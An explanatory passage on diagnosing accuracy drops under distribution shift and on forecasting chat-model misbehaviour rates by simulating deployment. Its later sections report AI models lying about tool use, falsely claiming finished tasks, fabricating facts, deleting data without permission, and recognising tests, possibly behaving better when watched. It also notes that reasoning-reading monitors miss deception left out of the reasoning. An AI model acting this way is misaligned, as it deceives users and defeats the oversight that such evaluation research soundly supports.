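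They also trained employment models on samples with too many young people. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under did 17.4 points worse on the general population, and DISDE attributed 17.2 of those points to inputs that were rarer in the development data than in the general population. Retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

In another version, the training data included all ages but still had too many young people. Inputs that were rarer in development accounted for 5.2 points of the drop, and familiar but harder inputs for 2.0. Retraining on reweighted data raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data, although the larger figure might suggest collecting some. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two parts is somewhat arbitrary, so if either part is large, a developer should try reweighting before paying for labels.

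The satellite study trained models on FMoW images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. It compared standard training with a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make the old and new images hard to tell apart. The researchers applied DISDE to each network's features instead of the raw pixels. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

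| Part of the drop | Standard training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder inputs | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed label relation | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Inputs rarer in development | 4.62 | 1.49 |
| Total | 7.40 | 7.03 |

DANN made the features from the two periods more alike, as intended, but the same features now went with different labels in each period. Reweighting on DANN's features would therefore fail to account for most of the drop. DANN was also no more accurate on the new images than standard training.

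### The same drop with more features

Whether a drop counts as concept shift depends on which features the analyst has recorded. In the photo example, the night error rate rose because fog became more common at night, while the model's accuracy in fog and in clear air stayed the same. An analyst who records only day and night sees a changed label relation. With fog recorded as well, DISDE gives a different answer for the same photos and the same model:

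| Part of the drop (points) | Day and night | Day, night and fog |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar but harder inputs | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Changed label relation | 2.1 | 0 |
| Inputs rarer in development | 10.3 | 12.5 |

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the label. When some values of such a variable become more or less common, covariate shift, label shift and concept shift can all appear together, although nothing has changed for any given value of the hidden variable. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every group, but a line fitted to all the groups together sloped downwards. Adding a recorded variable related to the hidden one improved predictions for new groups.

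A substitute of this kind may also be enough for estimating accuracy. For example, if nobody has recorded which photos show fog, visibility readings from a nearby weather station could be used instead.

### How common each cause is in tables of records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to find out which kind of shift lowers performance most in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, and compared accuracy between states, cities and years.

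A change in the relation between inputs and labels was the main cause of most large drops in accuracy. Among pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, it was the main cause in 80% by one count in the paper and 87% by another. Both counts refer to 169 pairs, but the paper also gives 169 as the total number of pairs in its main settings, including those with smaller drops, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

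The table shows seven pairs the researchers chose to represent a range of shifts. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in application accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to development accuracy.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop (points) | Share due to changed label relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| High income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
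| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| High income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift by sampling people by age, and the others occurred naturally. Development accuracy predicted application accuracy well only in the two cases where changes in the inputs accounted for most of the drop. In the other cases, a developer who picked the model with the best development score could easily have missed the best model for the application.

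Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables omit important features, such as local economic conditions. They expect less concept shift in photos and text, which usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. Their datasets cover only economics and transport, so the pattern could be different in medical records.

They also looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most between California and Puerto Rico:

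1. Use a domain classifier to weight both datasets towards the shared distribution.
2. Train one model on the weighted Californian data and another on the weighted Puerto Rican data.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts where the two models disagree most.

The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, business, education and law. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census. This shrank the drop in accuracy from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same feature brought no significant improvement for a move from California to South Dakota, so a feature that explains one shift may not help with another.

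Adding 250 labelled people from the group the tree had identified also improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 chosen at random.

### Finding the subgroups hit hardest

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The 2-point drop may not matter clinically if it affects all patients equally. But accuracy could instead have fallen by 20 points for a tenth of the patients and stayed the same for everyone else.

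Their method, called SHIFT, starts from a simpler split than DISDE's:

drop from changed inputs = average of R_P over Q − average of R_P over P

drop from changed label relation = average of (R_Q − R_P) over Q

For the road photos, this split gives 10 points of the drop that reweighting predicts and 5 that it misses. The split needs a development error rate for every kind of application input, so it can't handle snow photos if the development data had none. DISDE would count those photos under "inputs rarer in development".

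SHIFT then runs two rounds of statistical tests. Beforehand, the user chooses the smallest subgroup worth worrying about and the largest acceptable drop.

The first round tests whether performance has dropped by more than the acceptable amount in any subgroup of at least that size, with separate tests for changed inputs and for a changed relation between inputs and labels. In the road photos, the changed relation lowers performance by 5 points on average, which is within a limit of 7 points. The test could still detect the problem among night photos, where the drop from this change is 10 points.

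If the first round finds a problem, the second looks for a few variables that could explain it. If the inputs changed, SHIFT assumes that only the distribution of the chosen variables changed and that the other variables still depend on them as before. If the relation between inputs and labels changed, it assumes that the new outcome depends only on the chosen variables and the risk each case would have had before. It then tests whether this limited change leaves an unacceptable drop unexplained in any large enough subgroup. If the test finds none, SHIFT lists the variables as a possible explanation for an expert to check.

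Sparse joint shift also assumes that only a few variables changed, whereas SHIFT tests that idea. SHIFT's tests have less power on small samples, so the first round may miss a subgroup that is doing badly, and the second may fail to rule out wrong explanations and so produce a long list.

Singh and colleagues report that in simulations SHIFT identified the relevant changes, and on real data it led to corrections that improved performance. A correction can apply to a single subgroup, so the developer can leave the model unchanged for everyone else.

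### When the population changes and the data feed breaks

DISDE and SHIFT both assume the recorded data are correct. At the music service, where a database fault recorded active customers as inactive, DISDE would report concept shift. The usual remedy for concept shift is to collect new labels or features, but the company only needs to repair the database.

Leest and colleagues treat changes in the population and changes in how a system records it as separate mechanisms, since both can occur at once. Their approach, counterfactual model testing, recreates each change on old data with known labels.

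Suppose a music service predicts that every inactive user will leave. In development, 20% of users were inactive. The model was right about 60% of them and about 95% of active users, so its accuracy was 88%. Since then, the share of inactive users has risen to 30%, and a failed database join has also started recording zero activity for a random half of all users. The system now shows 65% of users as inactive. The developer can test the model as follows:

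1. Use the system's logs to find out which records the fault affected.
2. Estimate the real change in the population from the intact records, of which 30% show inactive users.
3. Weight the labelled development data so that 30% of users are inactive.
4. Set activity to zero for a random half of those users, and score the model.
5. Score it again without the fault, to see how much a repair would gain.

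| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Development data | 88% |
| Ordinary reweighting to 65% inactive | 72% |
| Population change and fault together | 53% |
| Population change alone | 84.5% |

Ordinary reweighting gives an estimate that is 19 points too high because it treats the wrongly recorded users as inactive. The last two rows show that repairing the join would recover 31.5 points. The population change alone lowers performance by only 3.5 points, so the repair is much more urgent than retraining.

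In a music-service experiment, Leest and colleagues combined a real fall in activity with a failed join. Reweighting estimated the F1 score with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change. They also tried optimal transport, which pairs each new record with an old one and assumes that the fault altered the record but not the outcome. Its error was 0.05 when only the join had failed, 0.41 when only users' behaviour had changed, and 0.36 when both had happened.

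Across several datasets with simulated faults, recreating both changes generally improved the estimates of current performance and of the gain from a repair. However, the method requires the company's monitoring logs to show which records a fault affected. Without that information, the developer can't recreate the fault or tell which records are intact.

It also leaves out changes in how an organisation records the labels, such as a hospital's switch to a new definition of sepsis.

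## Forecasting a language model's behaviour by simulating its deployment

A company about to release a chat model has no replies from real use to audit, but it usually has recent conversations between users and the model being replaced. It can have the new model answer the requests in those conversations and count how often the new model misbehaves.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast the rates of particular kinds of bad reply, such as a false claim about what a web search found. Most of these rates are below 100 per 100,000 replies, so errors would look tiny in percentage points. They therefore measure error as a ratio. If the true rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 are both off by a factor of two.

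### Why safety tests say little about rates

Safety testers usually write prompts by hand or pick real ones that made earlier models fail. Such prompts are good for finding a model's weaknesses, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary conversations. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On these prompts, GPT-5.1 gave forbidden help with violent crime 4.1% of the time, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use the rate fell from 35 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 20 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 gave forbidden help on 0.0% of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, but it still gave such help in about 11 per 100,000 replies in real use.

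Importance weighting can't easily make a set of hard prompts represent ordinary use, because the set contains few ordinary requests to give more weight. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the opening) and discard the rest.
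2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. For each behaviour, fix the instructions of an automatic grader, which is another language model. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real replies and compare the results.

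If a grader flags 24 of 200,000 simulated replies, for example, the forecast is 12 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 2.4.

The openings are the inputs, and the graders supply the labels. The forecast is an unweighted average, so it assumes users will bring similar openings to the new model. It can be wrong if the openings change, if the simulated conditions differ from the real service, or if the graders make mistakes.

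Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader marks both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half of all bad replies in each set, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and they will still agree. Checking a sample of replies by hand would reveal the missed ones. Some graders read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to judge whether it meant to deceive. They would miss deception that the model left out of its written reasoning.

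The simulation covers only one reply per opening, and the earlier replies come from the old model. After release, users will respond to the new model's replies and may change what they ask. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The conversations all came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so the results may not hold for those. They tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 involve harmful content and nine involve conduct such as deceiving the user.

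The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
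| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rates of harmful content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the prompts gave no prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Nine of the 13 cases come from retrospective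 tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Across all behaviours and all three releases, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

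The researchers' formal test also found no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. If a forecast gives a behaviour the rate p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the forecast's score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and common behaviours affect the average most. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Its success in forecasting lying about tools did not make up for its errors in forecasting fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

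Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and on only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. The forecast of no change is also easy to beat on the first 11 behaviours, because it is always wrong there by at least 1.5-fold.

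The researchers registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above use the April forecasts, so they don't show how well OpenAI could have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour at launch. The March forecasts were not significantly better than estimates from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were significantly better (p = 0.006), although the evidence weakened (p = 0.047) once the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse.

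### Where the errors came from

After the release, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own users. This let them split each error in two:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / simulated rate on new openings) × (simulated rate on new openings / actual rate)

The first factor measures the effect of the change in openings, because the model and the simulated conditions are the same in both rates. The second measures the mismatch between the simulation and the real service. The two can partly cancel. If the old openings make the forecast too high by a factor of 2 and the simulated conditions make it too low by a factor of 3, the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5.

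The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

Other work confirms that the way a company runs a model can matter a lot. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applied conformal prediction to eight small language models to produce sets of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The paper varied two settings, the numerical precision of the model and its temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers. When the settings were the same in calibration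 and use, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. In one comparison with different settings, the figure fell to 63.9%, although the models and the questions were the same.

A developer can measure this mismatch before release by simulating the old model on its own openings and comparing the results with its known rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, does this for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar conduct. Several errors in the second category were too large to be due to chance.

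The card compares the simulated rates of the old and new models to cancel errors that affect both equally. It forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. A developer could multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's, but this doesn't always help. For GPT-5.4, it would have raised the forecast for harassment from 36.5 to 54.4 per 100,000, closer to the actual 63.4. For non-violent crime, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual 11.4.

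OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the attention to real traffic but complains that many of the card's measurements aren't comparable with earlier ones. To build a track record, a developer needs to keep the old graders and software until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

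The age of the openings also matters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the service. They suggest using the most recent openings. Similarly, the latest benchmark score was a better forecast than the average of old scores.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

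A coding agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. To simulate its work exactly, the developer would have to restore everything the agent could reach. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems instead could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleted data.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had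 all of them. Random guessing would produce this error 50% of the time.

This test shows whether a simulation looks real, which doesn't guarantee that it gives the right rates. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

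OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of them for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% range for the fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Astra also showed more signs of suspecting that it was being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret.

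### When a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 could recognise a test or thought about one. For the first measure, they showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. For the other two, monitors read the model's chain of thought. The ranges cover different groups of tests.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real use |
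|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests and that all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

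A model that recognises a test may behave differently because of it. OpenAI states on its alignment research blog that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Reweighting the test prompts can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives users in 1% of requests of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test prompt, the measured rate of deception will be zero however the prompts are weighted. Importance weighting fails here because it assumes that the model behaves the same way on a given input in development and in the application.

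A developer could instead treat the signs of a test as part of the input. Test prompts would then have features that real requests lack, so the two would not overlap. Either way, the developer needs test conversations that the model can't tell from real ones.

Later models may be harder to test than GPT-5.2. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reports that one model's awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of a training run. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's comparison of real and simulated work, because several models had produced the original tasks. There, the judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time.

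When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and according to the same card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, and the forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raise the possibility that Astra behaves well in safety tests because it recognises them. The simulation makes this less likely for coding work but can't rule it out.

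Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable. A reply under the forum version of the OpenAI announcement notes that models also suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which happens in real use too.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers usually can't get a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversation openings from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

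*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates estimated from WildChat and those in real use. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks as for ordinary chat. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, so it contains little that resembles the work of a modern agent. Even so, when given the openings of WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use.

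Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for deception and similar conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. Hiding it matters more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without it.

Openings from public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This may only mean that both methods reflect a model's general quality. GPT-5.4 could also favour OpenAI's models, and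 the researchers had no private data from the other companies to check the rates of flagged replies against.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in every 10 million. If the behaviour appeared once in the first million, the estimated rate would be ten times too high.

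A simulation with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If a million simulated conversations contain no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3 per million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a month would have about 300 failures a month. In OpenAI's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

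Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, because nobody has written a grader for it. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found nothing new. They calculate that this rules out any new behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 or more, since it would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times. The calculation assumes that their automatic search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations before that model's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

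One way to study rare failures is to sample more heavily from conversations where they seem likely, then weight the results as in a stratified audit. OpenAI's LASER tool could help with the sampling. It uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

Another approach is to make failures more common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a variant of the model with less safety training, which misbehaves far more often. They blend the two models' scores for each possible next word and use the blends to estimate how often the original model fails. For Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took a thirtieth as many replies as ordinary sampling. If the same saving held for a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, one million replies would be enough where ordinary sampling needs 30 million.

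Neither approach helps if the old openings contain nothing that could trigger the failure. For example, if the new model has a tool for making payments, conversations from before the tool existed won't show how often it pays the wrong person.
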